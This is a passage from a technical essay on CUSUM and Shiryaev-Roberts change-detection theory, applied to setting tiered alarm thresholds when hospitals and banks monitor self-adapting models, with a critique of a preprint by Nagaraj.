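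CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when the statistic is at zero at the time of the change. The statistic cannot be lower than zero, and starting higher cannot lengthen the delay. If two copies of the detector receive the same readings after the change, one starting at zero and the other higher, both add the same amounts and have the same floor. The second copy therefore never falls below the first and reaches h no later. This lets a hospital estimate the worst-case delay by simulation without searching through change points and histories. As Veeravalli and Banerjee note, it only has to start each run at zero, use changed readings throughout and average the delays.

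Without the floor, J would be infinite, because earlier readings could push the sum arbitrarily low. J is also infinite for an EWMA with normal readings unless the operator adds a floor. Part of CUSUM's advantage under this criterion therefore comes from histories that almost never occur, and Veeravalli and Banerjee acknowledge that the measure is somewhat pessimistic.

### Why the ARL is at least e^h

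The false-alarm guarantee comes from an older procedure, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The test chooses between two hypotheses by adding up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that when readings are independent, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer readings on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

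A CUSUM is a series of these tests with thresholds at 0 and h. Each test keeps a running total that starts at zero. If the total falls to zero or below, the test ends in favor of "no change" and the next one begins. If the total reaches h, the detector raises an alarm.

If a test reaches h, the log-likelihood ratios of its readings add up to at least h, so that sequence of readings is at least e^h times as probable under f1 as under f0. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 under f1, so they add up to at most e^(-h) under f0. When nothing has changed, each test therefore has a chance of at most e^(-h) of raising a false alarm, and it takes at least e^h tests on average to produce one. Every test uses at least one reading, so the ARL is at least e^h.

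The bound is safe but loose. With h = 3.71 it guarantees an ARL of only 41, while the actual figure in the hospital example is about 250. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call Wald's bounds of this kind very imprecise. In the normal case, three effects account for the missing factor of six, each lengthening the ARL by a factor of nearly two. First, the average test lasts nearly two readings instead of one. Second, the last reading usually carries the sum past h, so an alarm is stronger evidence than h alone. Third, even after a change, only about half of the tests that start from zero reach h before they fall back, but the bound is calculated as if all of them did.

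### Why the delay is about h/D

After the change, each reading adds D to the sum on average, so a sum that starts at zero needs about h/D readings to reach h. Wald's identity formalizes this argument: the average total when a sum stops equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. The estimate h/D is inexact because the sum usually ends somewhat above h, which takes extra readings, and the floor cancels some early falls, which saves readings. These two effects nearly offset each other in the normal example.

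The table compares the formulas with the standard approximation that gave h = 3.71 earlier. All the figures are illustrative and assume a shift of one standard deviation, for which D = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed ARL, e^h | Approximate ARL | h/D | Approximate worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.71 | 41 | 250 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 5.97 | 390 | 2,500 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 8.27 | 3,900 | 25,000 | 16.5 | 16.9 |

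False alarms become exponentially rarer as h rises, but the delay grows in proportion to h. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four and a half readings to the delay, whether the starting point is an ARL of 250 or 2,500. This makes it practical to monitor a model that updates often. With 100 updates a day and the required ARL of 25,000, the delay is 17 readings, or around four hours. For a model that updates once a day, the delay is eight readings, or eight days.

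The delay depends much more on the size of the shift. Because D is d²/2 for normal readings, halving the shift quadruples the delay at the same h. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change too small to see on a plot of the readings. Each reading then provides an average of only 0.005 units of evidence, and their Bayesian detector took around 500 readings to raise an alarm.

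### Lorden's limit and Moustakides's exact result

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest possible one tends to 1 as the required ARL, γ, goes to infinity. He set h = ln γ, which guarantees an ARL of at least γ by the bound above and gives a delay that approaches (ln γ)/D. He then used the optimality of Wald's test to show that no other rule with this ARL can improve on (ln γ)/D by any fixed percentage in the limit.

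The delay formula (ln γ)/D is proved only for γ approaching infinity, so it is a poor guide for an organisation with an ARL of 250. For the one-standard-deviation shift, it gives 11.0 readings, about 40% more than the 7.8 that CUSUM needs. At an ARL of 25,000, it is still 20% too high.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule at a finite γ, not only in the limit, as long as its threshold makes the ARL equal to γ. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) states that the result holds for every γ of 1 or more. An organisation that wants an ARL of 250 and uses the safe value h = ln 250 = 5.52 will get an ARL of about 1,600 and a delay of 11.4 readings. It will have fewer false alarms than it was willing to accept, but each real alarm will come more than three readings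 later than it could have. To get the optimal rule for an ARL of 250, the organisation has to calculate the threshold that gives that ARL.

Nagaraj's preprint conflates the two results in a theorem credited to both Lorden and Moustakides, which states that CUSUM minimises the worst-case delay "as γ → ∞". The limit comes from Lorden's result, whereas Moustakides proved an exact minimum. The error weakens Nagaraj's case, because an ARL of 250 is far from infinite and only the exact result establishes that CUSUM is the best rule there.

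Nagaraj also describes a continuous-time CUSUM for models that learn almost continuously, and claims that it is similarly optimal when it sums log-likelihood ratios. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* gives this claim some support by extending the exact result to continuously observed processes whose movements in separate periods of equal length are independent and follow the same distribution. Nagaraj does not show that a learning model's divergence behaves this way.

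### Pollak's average delay and the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure

Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure in 1985. It still takes the worst change point, but averages over the earlier readings instead of taking the worst ones:

sup_n E_n[T - n | T ≥ n]

The condition T ≥ n excludes histories in which the detector had already raised a false alarm. Pollak's formula also leaves out Lorden's extra 1, so an alarm on the first changed reading counts as a delay of zero.

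CUSUM gains nothing from the milder measure. Its worst change point is the very first reading, when the statistic is certain to be at zero, so its delay is the same under both measures apart from the extra 1. Other rules can gain, and CUSUM is no longer exactly optimal. Its main competitor is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which updates a statistic R, starting from zero, by

R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})·f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)

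and raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold B. CUSUM looks for the single starting time that best explains the readings as a change. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times, so it also uses the evidence for the second-best and third-best candidates.

Its false-alarm guarantee is simpler than CUSUM's. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a reading averages 1, so R grows by an average of exactly 1 per reading. The ARL therefore equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least B. For the eight hospital readings, R is 62 after day 7 and 257 after day 8. Setting B = 250 guarantees an ARL of at least 250 and would raise the alarm on day 8, the same day as the CUSUM with h = 3.71.

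Veeravalli and Banerjee compare each rule's delay with the best possible delay under Pollak's measure as the ARL grows. For CUSUM, the ratio of the two tends to 1. The Shiryaev-Roberts delay stays within a fixed number of readings of the best, and the difference tends to zero for versions that start above zero. Pollak's version draws its starting value at random from the distribution that R settles into when no alarm has occurred. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) reports that the exact optimality of this version remained an open question for more than two decades. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a well-chosen fixed starting value gives shorter delays than the random one at every change point.

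Shiryaev-Roberts is exactly optimal, but for a different measure. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that, among rules with the required ARL, it minimises the sum of the expected delays over all possible change points. This amounts to minimising the average delay for a change that occurs after the detector has been running and restarting for a long time. For a hospital that expects to monitor a model for years, that may be a more natural aim than protection against the worst history. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) accordingly predicts that CUSUM will do better on Lorden's measure and Shiryaev-Roberts on this one.

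### Shiryaev's problem with a prior and costs

Lorden and Pollak treat the change point as completely unknown. Albert Shiryaev had earlier studied the case in which the organisation has a prior, a probability distribution for the change point that it settles on before seeing any readings. In his version the change has the same probability, ρ, of beginning at each reading if it has not begun already. The detector keeps track of p, the probability that the change has happened given all the readings so far. Each new reading updates p in two steps:

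q = p + (1 - p)ρ

new p = qL/(qL + 1 - q), where L = f1(x)/f0(x)

The first step allows for the chance that the change has just begun, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. The detector raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold A. Shiryaev proved that this rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. It also minimises the total penalty when each reading of delay counts as one unit and a false alarm counts as λ units. If a needless sign-off is as bad for a bank as 50 readings of undetected change, λ is 50, and λ and ρ then determine the best threshold.

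Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule for a shift of one standard deviation with ρ = 0.01, so the change came after 100 readings on average. The average delay was 8.9 readings when the threshold gave a 5.9% chance of a false alarm, 13.9 readings at 0.56%, and 18.6 readings at 0.056%. Each roughly tenfold reduction in the chance of a false alarm added about five readings of delay, so the exponential trade-off holds here too.

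The person who has to act on the statistic p can read it directly as the probability that a change has already occurred, which is not possible with C. With ρ = 0.01, the eight hospital readings give a probability of 40% after day 7 and 73% after day 8. But these figures depend heavily on the prior. If the hospital thought a change ten times less likely, with ρ = 0.001, the same readings would give only 21% after day 8. As ρ tends to zero, with suitable penalties for false alarms and delay, Shiryaev's rule becomes Shiryaev-Roberts. Shiryaev-Roberts is therefore roughly the Bayesian rule for an organisation with almost no expectation of when a change will come.

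### Which criterion suits a governance body

Moustakides later compared the criteria by imagining an adversary who chooses the change point to make the delay as long as possible, an approach Veeravalli and Banerjee summarise. Lorden's criterion gives the delay when the adversary can see the readings, and Pollak's gives the delay when the adversary knows only how the detector performs on average. In Shiryaev's problem the adversary has no choice, because the distribution of the change point is fixed.

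Lorden's criterion therefore suits a regulator that relies on telemetry from a firm's own system. The firm can watch C and release a risky update just after C returns to zero, but the worst-case guarantee covers that timing. The guarantee doesn't cover a firm that also controls the size of the change, for example by dividing an update into small steps, because the theorem fixes f1 in advance.

Pollak's criterion is usually realistic enough in a hospital, because the timing of a new treatment guideline or a pandemic does not depend on what the chart shows. It also suits a committee whose members cannot agree on a prior for the change point, because taking the worst case over every possible prior leads back to Pollak's measure, as *Minimax Optimality of Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Drift Change Detection* (2016) explains.

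Shiryaev's approach requires more information and uses it better. A bank that has run hundreds of similar models for a decade can estimate how often they change and what an unnecessary review costs. But the bank should check the assumption of a constant ρ, because a vendor's quarterly releases make changes much more likely on some days than on others.

The choice between Lorden's and Pollak's criteria matters less as false alarms become rarer, because CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts have the same delay to a first approximation at long ARLs. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that differences appear at moderate false-alarm rates. A tier that triggers an automatic test is more likely to operate at such rates than one that needs an executive's signature. CUSUM's simplicity is a reasonable argument for using it at either tier, but anyone who calls it "optimal" should name the criterion.

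### Whether the theorem covers behavioural divergence

Nagaraj's detector adds up the raw divergence minus k. The optimality theorem covers this sum only if the log-likelihood ratio for a reading y equals a(y - k), where a is some positive constant. Multiplying every step by a changes only the scale of the threshold. Nagaraj acknowledges the restriction but states it too loosely, by allowing an "affine" match. Such a match could include an added constant, which would amount to changing k and so produce a different detector.

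Normal readings with a shifted mean satisfy the condition. Behavioural divergence is unlikely to be normal, though, because it cannot be negative and will probably be small for most updates and large for a few. An exponential distribution is a more plausible starting point. With mean m, its density is (1/m)·exp(-y/m). If the mean rises from m0 to m1, the log-likelihood ratio is

y(1/m0 - 1/m1) - ln(m1/m0)

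This is linear in y, so the theorem applies. The reference value is the reading at which the ratio equals zero:

k = m0·m1·ln(m1/m0)/(m1 - m0)

For a doubling of the mean, k is 1.39·m0. The usual rule sets k halfway between the normal and shifted means, which gives 1.5·m0. That is the right value for a rise to 2.4 times the normal mean, so using the rule here does little harm. In the invented example, where ordinary divergences of 0.006 later rise to 0.03, the formula gives k = 0.012, close to the 0.01 used there.

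The delay does change for exponential data. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so doubling the mean is again a shift of one standard deviation. But D is now m1/m0 - 1 - ln(m1/m0), which is 0.31 for a doubling, compared with 0.5 for the normal distribution, so detection takes about 60% longer at the same h.

The exponential is a gamma distribution, and the formula for k holds for any gamma distribution whose mean changes while its shape stays the same. The divergence of a small update is roughly a sum of squared changes. If those changes are normal, independent and equally variable when measured by their effect on the outputs, the divergence follows a gamma distribution, and a general increase in their size changes its mean but not its shape. CUSUM on the raw divergence would then be exactly optimal.

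The optimality claim does not hold when a model starts to move steadily in one direction, which may be the more worrying case for a validator. Such movement changes the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. The log-likelihood ratio then rises less and less steeply with the reading, so the optimal detector would give a very large divergence less weight than Nagaraj's detector does. Nagaraj calls this detector "near-optimal" outside the linear case but gives no bound on how much longer its delay might be.

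### What remains without a log-likelihood ratio

CUSUM can still control false alarms when it isn't optimal. If k is above the normal mean and very large readings are rare enough, there is a positive number θ for which exp(θ(y - k)) averages 1 in normal operation. The earlier argument about repeated tests then gives an ARL of at least e^(θh). For log-likelihood ratios, θ is 1. For other readings, the organisation can estimate it from the baseline. False alarms still fall exponentially as h rises, although another detector might respond faster at the same ARL.

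This guarantee depends on the choice of k. Taken literally, Nagaraj's definition sets k equal to the normal mean of the divergence. The only θ that satisfies the condition is then zero, and the guarantee shrinks to an ARL of at least 1. In the exponential formula, k equals m0 only in the limit as m1 approaches m0, where the detector is tuned to no change.

When readings are normally distributed, the ARL at k = 0 grows with roughly the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. An ARL of 250 then requires a threshold of about 14.6, compared with 3.71 at k = 0.5, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation doubles to about 15 readings. At an ARL of 2,500 the delay is about 50 readings, compared with 12 at k = 0.5. Anyone who adopts Nagaraj's trigger should therefore decide what increase in divergence would matter and set k between the mean before that increase and the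 mean after it.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

Readings scored 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer satisfy the linear condition exactly, because their log-likelihood ratio is linear. For a doubling of the Basel exception rate from 1% to 2%, that ratio gives the reference value of 0.0144. The exact result still depends on other assumptions.

The theorem requires the distributions before and after the change to be known. A bank can estimate the normal error rate, with some uncertainty, but it has to choose the rate after the change. CUSUM will usually still detect a change larger or smaller than the one chosen, but more slowly than a detector designed for that change. The readings must also be independent, both before and after the change. Consecutive updates to a self-adapting model may not be independent if they learn from overlapping data, since a large divergence would then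 tend to follow another large one. Methods for unknown distributions and dependent readings exist, but without the exact guarantee. The theorem also covers only a single alarm at a single threshold, not what a second tier should do after the first has responded.

Finally, the theorem assumes one abrupt change that lasts until the detector finds it, but some faults are temporary. If a broken data feed corrupts a hospital model's inputs for three days, a detector with an average delay of eight days will probably miss the episode, and an alarm the following week comes too late for the patients affected. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may be inappropriate for short-lived changes when late detection is too harmful. For a fault like the hospital's, the probability of an alarm within the three days is a more useful measure than the average delay.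 Self-adapting models can also violate the assumption, since they may keep changing after the first shift. By the time of the alarm, the readings may no longer follow the f1 for which the organisation designed its detector.

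## Calculating thresholds for several tiers

Moustakides's theorem shows that CUSUM is the best rule at a required ARL, but it does not give the threshold, h, that produces that ARL. Setting h to the logarithm of the ARL is safe but delays every real alarm unnecessarily. For normally distributed readings, a formula from David Siegmund's 1985 book *Sequential Analysis* gives a much closer threshold, and an organisation can apply it to each tier.

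### Siegmund's approximation

Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1. Let Δ be their true mean minus k, and let b = h + 1.166. Then

ARL = (e^(-2Δb) + 2Δb - 1)/(2Δ²)

When Δ is zero, the formula reduces to b². When the mean is at its normal value of zero, Δ equals -k and the formula gives the ARL. When the mean has shifted, the formula gives the detection delay for a sum that starts at zero, which is the worst case.

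Siegmund's method replaces the sum with a continuous random motion that drifts by Δ per reading and cannot fall below zero. Let u(x) be the mean time this motion takes to reach b from a starting height x. Then u satisfies u''/2 + Δu' = -1, with u(b) = 0 at the threshold and u'(0) = 0 at the floor, and the formula above gives u(0). A real sum moves in jumps, so it usually lands a little beyond the threshold on the way up and a little beyond zero on the way down. The average excess is about 0.583 standard deviations at each end, which adds up to the 1.166.

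The table compares the formula with run lengths that SAS, a statistical software company, published in 1999 for one-sided charts. Both columns use k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Siegmund's formula | SAS table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 938 | 931 |
| 0.25 | 141.9 | 141.7 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The formula is just as close at h = 3. It gives average run lengths of 118.6 with no shift and 17.36 when the true mean equals k. R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, lists published values of 117.4 and 17.35.

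Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked the formula against 10,000 simulated runs for each setting. At an ARL of 200 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives 7.34 readings and the simulations gave between 7.31 and 7.46. For a shift of 3.5, the formula gives 1.50 and the simulations gave about 1.73. They conclude that the error is at most 2%, but their results support this only for shifts up to about 1.5. For larger shifts, the formula's result is up to 13% too low, though that is only a quarter of a reading.

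The formula is also useful for checking published tables. For k = 0.25 and h = 6 with no shift, the SAS table lists an ARL of 350.80, while the formula gives 251. Run lengths depend only on h and on the difference between the true mean and k, so this entry should equal the one for k = 0.5, h = 6 and a shift of 0.25, which is 250.80. The first digit of 350.80 is almost certainly a misprint. A hospital that copied the entry would get false alarms 40% more often than planned.

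To find the threshold for a chosen ARL, the organisation has to solve the formula for b. For k = 0.5 the equation is b = ln(ARL/2 + b + 1), which can be solved quickly by repeated substitution. For an ARL of 250, a first guess of b = 5 gives ln(131) = 4.875, and a second round gives 4.874. Subtracting 1.166 gives h = 3.71.

### Two tiers with one reading a day

Suppose the hospital wants one false Tier 2 alarm per 250 working days, as Nagaraj suggests, and one false Tier 3 alarm per 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. The Tier 3 rate is only an illustration. With k = 0.5, the thresholds are h1 = 3.71 for Tier 2 and h2 = 6.66 for Tier 3.

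After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM reaches h1 in 7.8 days on average and h2 in 13.7 days. Making false alarms twenty times rarer therefore adds about six days of delay. The hospital can use those six days to complete a shadow test before the matter reaches the person who signs off.

Individual delays vary widely around these averages. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the delay for this size of shift had a standard deviation of more than half its mean, for example 4.2 readings around a mean of 7.3. Some real changes will therefore take two weeks to reach Tier 2, and some will pass through both tiers within a few days.

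The 7.8-day delay assumes that the sum is at zero when the change begins. In a detector that has been running for a while, the sum is often slightly above zero, which shortens the delay. For a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4, SAS gives a delay of 8.38 readings from a start at zero, while the R documentation for *xcusum.ad* lists a published figure of 7.68 for a chart that has been running for some time.

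If the sum keeps running after a false Tier 2 alarm at h1, the chance that it reaches h2 before returning to zero is roughly e^-(6.66 - 3.71), or 5%. The Tier 3 approver will therefore see few false alarms, provided that real changes are not extremely rare.

Watching for falls as well as rises doubles the number of false alarms. To keep an overall ARL of 250, each of the two sums needs an ARL of 500, which raises h1 to 4.38 and the delay to 9.1 days. A hospital that worries only about rising error rates can detect them more than a day sooner by running one sum.

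### Why Tier 3 does not mean a more serious change

The CUSUM statistic measures evidence of a change, not its severity, so even a minor change can reach Tier 3 if it lasts. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is only half of k, so the sum still tends to drift down, but more slowly than it would without a shift. Random variation then carries it to h1 after about 64 days on average and to h2 after about 360. With a shift of 3 standard deviations, the sum crosses h1 in about two days and h2 in about three.

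In the hospital example, the smaller shift takes the error rate from 8% to 8.3%, or fewer than two extra errors a day. The larger shift takes it to about 12%, or 16 extra errors a day. Both end at Tier 3, and the CUSUM statistic may be similar at the time of each alarm.

The time between tiers is a better clue to the size of a shift, because a large shift passes from h1 to h2 in about a day and a small one can take months. It is still only a rough guide to harm, since by the time they reach Tier 3, the small shift has caused about 490 extra errors and the large one about 50. Reviewers would misread the small shift if they treated every Tier 3 alarm as an emergency, but they would overlook most of the errors if they dismissed slow alarms as trivial.

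### One statistic or separate detectors

Nagaraj's proposal compares a single statistic with two thresholds. This design has strong theoretical support if both tiers are meant to detect the same change. The log-likelihood ratio depends on the distributions before and after the change, not on the ARL, so the same running total is optimal at h1 for an ARL of 250 and at h2 for an ARL of 5,000, and a second detector could not improve either delay. The tiers also trigger in the right order, because the running total must reach h1 before h2 or at the same reading.

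If the tiers are meant for different sizes of change, one value of k cannot suit them all. Bourazas notes that a small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and that a large k does the opposite. Each tier can instead have its own CUSUM with its own k. Queensland's hospital monitoring scheme also ties its tiers to different sizes of change.

The table compares the two designs by the mean number of readings until an alarm. The separate Tier 2 detector has k = 0.25 and h = 6, which suits a shift of half a standard deviation, and the separate Tier 3 detector has k = 1 and h = 3.5, which suits a shift of two standard deviations. Their run lengths come from the SAS table, with the misprint corrected. Those for the single statistic come from Siegmund's formula for shifts of up to one standard deviation and from an extension of the SAS table for larger shifts.

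| Lasting shift | One statistic, Tier 2 | One statistic, Tier 3 | Separate, Tier 2 | Separate, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 5,000 | 251 | 5,341 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 361 | 51 | 944 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 61 | 21 | 200 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The separate detectors come closer to sorting changes by size. A shift of 0.5 takes 200 readings to reach Tier 3 instead of 61, while a shift of 2 takes 4.3 instead of 5.1. However, a small shift that nobody corrects will still reach Tier 3 eventually.

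Separate detectors also don't guarantee that the tiers alarm in order. For a shift of 3, the Tier 3 alarm comes before the Tier 2 alarm on average, so the written rule has to make a Tier 3 alarm trigger the Tier 2 tests as well. Nagaraj's tier labels suggest different kinds of update, so they would fit separate detectors better than they fit the preprint's single statistic.

An organisation can weight several detectors so that they share one false-alarm allowance. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey by Halme and Koivunen (2026), describes running a separate CUSUM in parallel for each possible change. Each change has a weight p, the weights add up to 1, and the threshold for that change rises by ln(1/p). If a bank gives large shifts a weight of 0.1, their threshold rises by 2.3 on the log-likelihood scale. As the ARL grows, the delay stays within a fixed number of readings of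 the shortest possible, whichever of the listed changes occurs. The survey presents the method for an unknown set of affected sensors, but the method works equally well for a list of shift sizes.

### Estimating the size of the shift after an alarm

Neither design shows the reviewer how large the change is, so someone has to estimate it. The quickest way is to divide the CUSUM statistic by the number of readings since it was last at zero and add k. In the eight-day hospital example, this gives 4.5/6 + 0.5 = 1.25 standard deviations, which is the average of the six readings from day 3 to day 8.

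This estimate tends to be too high, because an alarm is more likely to follow a run of unusually high readings. Even when nothing has changed, the rare runs that carry the sum to a high threshold have readings that average close to 1, which is the shift that k = 0.5 is designed to detect. The readings that caused an alarm therefore cannot be used to tell whether it was false.

The average of 16 new daily readings has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations, which is enough to distinguish a shift of one standard deviation from no shift. If the hospital can check 6,400 outputs at once instead of the usual 400 a day, it can get the same precision in a day rather than 16, provided that the outputs come from the current model and current patients. This would be a good use of the Tier 2 response, because it would give the Tier 3 approver an estimate of the size of the change as well as evidence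 that it happened.

Another approach is to estimate the shift while the detector runs. Halme and Koivunen describe a CUSUM that estimates the mean after the change from a sliding window of recent readings and uses that estimate in the log-likelihood ratio for the next reading. The window excludes the reading being scored, so a high reading cannot influence its own weight. A short window gives a noisy estimate, but a long one responds slowly. In one of their simulations, they ran versions with windows of 30 to 80 readings in parallel.

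### What happens to the sum during a Tier 2 review

With one statistic and two thresholds, resetting the sum to zero at h1 makes Tier 3 almost unreachable. A single reading would have to raise the sum from below 3.71 to 6.66 or more, which requires a reading of at least 3.45. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, at most about 1% of Tier 2 alarms would involve such a jump. Reaching Tier 3 would take at least 750 working days (three years) on average, instead of 14 days, while the hospital received a Tier 2 alarm about every eight days.

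If the sum is not reset after an alarm, it can still rise to the Tier 3 threshold, but it may also cross h1 several times after a single false alarm. It starts a little above h1 and falls by an average of 0.5 a day, so it takes around nine days to return to zero. The rule should treat all crossings in that period as one alarm and count a new one only after the sum has returned to zero. Otherwise, there will be more shadow tests than the ARL implies.

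Resetting only the Tier 2 sum and keeping a separate one for Tier 3, as suggested earlier, avoids both problems. Tier 3 then keeps its ARL of 5,000 and its delay of 13.7 days whatever happens at Tier 2.

A hospital that prefers to keep one sum and reset it could escalate on repeated alarms instead. If false Tier 2 alarms come once every 250 days, the chance that another follows within 13 days is about 5%. Sending that second alarm to Tier 3 would produce roughly one false escalation per 5,000 days, as before. A real shift of one standard deviation would produce two alarms in about 16 days on average, slightly later than with the two-threshold rule. However, the second alarm would sometimes come more than 13 days after the first and so would not escalate.

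A partial reset suits a review that finds no cause but does not rule one out. SAS's software can calculate run lengths for a sum with a head start, meaning one that begins above zero. If the hospital restarts the Tier 2 sum at half of h1, a shift that the testers missed will trigger the next alarm in about five days instead of eight. If there was no shift, the chance of another false alarm before the sum first returns to zero is about 8%.

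None of these rules works if the testers find a real change and approve it. The readings then have a new mean, and a detector that still uses the old one will raise an alarm about every eight days for as long as the model stays in use. Approval therefore has to include setting a new baseline for the detector.

### Reference values and skewed readings

Nagaraj's definition sets k at the normal mean, so Δ is zero when nothing has changed. Under Siegmund's formula, this reduces the ARL at h = 5 from about 938 to 38. Both figures agree with the SAS table to within 1%. A bank that expected a false alarm every four years would get one every two months.

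Nagaraj's experiment does not follow this definition. Nagaraj describes setting k at the mean divergence, but the results use the 95th percentile. If readings are normally distributed, the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which would suit a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations and would be slow to detect much smaller ones. With this k, the detector raised no false alarms in 150 simulated streams of 5,000 updates each, and Nagaraj reports an ARL of more than 5,000.

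If false alarms come at a steady rate, zero alarms in 750,000 readings imply with 95% confidence that the ARL is at least 250,000. That is a thousand times the 250 readings that Nagaraj's suggestion implies for a model updated once a day. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the trigger would behave at the recommended setting, where both false and real alarms would come sooner.

Siegmund's formula also assumes normal readings. Suppose behavioural divergence instead follows the exponential distribution considered earlier, and the organisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation before using k = 0.5. The ARL would be about 80 instead of 250 at h1 = 3.71, and about 510 instead of 5,000 at h2 = 6.66. The error grows with the threshold because the ARL at a high threshold depends more on how often extreme readings occur. To get the intended rates, the organisation would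 need thresholds of about 5.5 and 10.5.

Other distributions generally have no exact formula, and Halme and Koivunen recommend finding the threshold by simulation. The organisation draws readings at random from its baseline, runs the detector until it raises an alarm, repeats this many times and averages the run lengths. It then adjusts h and starts again. When nothing has changed, the standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 runs give the ARL to within about 1% and 1,000 runs to within about 3%. These percentages cover only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the baseline contains few extreme readings, the simulated ARL for Tier 3 may still be far from the true one.

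### What an ARL means over a year

A threshold with an ARL of 250 days can raise a false alarm well before day 250. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the standard deviation of the run length was almost equal to its mean, for example 196 readings for an ARL of about 198, as expected when a false alarm is equally likely on any day. The chance of at least one false alarm within n readings is then about 1 - e^(-n/ARL).

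For an ARL of 250, this gives the 63% chance in the first year mentioned earlier, and half of all first false alarms come within 173 days. For Tier 3's ARL of 5,000, the chance is about 5% in the first year and 22% over five years. A board that wants no more than a 5% chance of a needless sign-off in a year should therefore ask for an ARL of nearly 5,000 days. The chance per year is clearer to decision-makers than the ARL, which suggests that false alarms arrive on a schedule.

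### Many models at once

With twenty independent monitors, each with an ARL of 250, a false alarm occurs about every 12.5 days. For the whole portfolio to average one every 250 days, each monitor needs an ARL of 5,000. This raises each model's Tier 2 threshold from 3.71 to 6.66 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 7.8 days to 13.7.

A bank may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of its alarms that are false. The expected share is called the false discovery rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite ARL can keep this rate below 100% in every case. If no model ever changes, a longer ARL delays the first false alarm but does not prevent it. When the bank stops to act on that alarm, every model it has flagged is unchanged.

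Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring and limit the result to α. A bank chooses α in advance by dividing the highest false discovery rate it will accept by the expected number of monitoring days. For example, if a bank monitors for 250 days on average, an α of 0.0004 keeps its false discovery rate to at most 10%.

The main procedure starts with a CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each of K models. In the CUSUM version, each model's score is e^C, where C is the sum of log-likelihood ratios. The procedure finds the largest r for which at least r models score K/(αr) or more, and reports the r models with the highest scores. With K = 20 and α = 0.0004, a model must score 50,000 (C = 10.8) to be reported alone, but only 10,000 (C = 9.2) to be reported as one of five. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 22 days to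 detect in the first case and about 19 in the second.

This threshold adds delay compared with 6.66, but when no model has changed, the bank's chance of a false report in the year is at most 10%, against 63% at the lower threshold. The 10% limit is cautious, since the actual chance would be about 2% if the readings were independent and normal. This is partly because the proof allows the models' readings to depend on one another, as they probably do when models are built on the same data, provided that each statistic remains valid given the readings from all the models.

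Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran simulations with 100 streams, a shift of half a standard deviation and an error limit of 5% over 400 readings. In these, their procedure reported more of the true changes, and reported them sooner, than an adjusted version of Gandy and Lau's 2013 CUSUM method. Bayesian methods did well when the changes followed the methods' assumed prior.

The right guarantee depends on when people look at the results. Gandy and Lau's original method limits the false discovery rate at each fixed date, which suits a committee that receives a report every quarter. That limit isn't guaranteed for a team that acts as soon as an alarm sounds, because the alarm then determines the date. A 2026 method by Lee and colleagues also works at fixed dates and lets sensors join and leave the network. A bank whose list of models changes every month would need the same flexibility.

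A stricter option limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas achieve this by giving less weight to later change points, so a late change needs more evidence. One of their weightings may raise the evidence needed for a change on day 250 by about 11 log-likelihood units. For a shift of one standard deviation, this delays detection by about 22 days. That delay is hard to justify for a model that a bank expects to use for years.

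When one cause, such as an update to a shared system, affects many models, a bank can add up the CUSUM statistics of all the models and compare the total with one threshold. Halme and Koivunen report that this works well even if the change reaches the models at different times. The total combines evidence too weak to raise an alarm in any single model, but it does not identify which models have changed, so it suits a tier that starts an investigation better than one that withdraws a particular model.

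Labels may also be too scarce to check every model every day. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rotation for an organisation that can observe only one stream at a time. The organisation observes one model until its CUSUM statistic reaches the threshold or falls to zero, and moves on to the next model if it falls to zero. Under certain conditions, this rule has nearly the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms are rare. It is a practical way to assign a small team of reviewers, although a model at the back of the queue isn't checked until the statistics for the models ahead of it have fallen to zero.

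### Setting thresholds by cost

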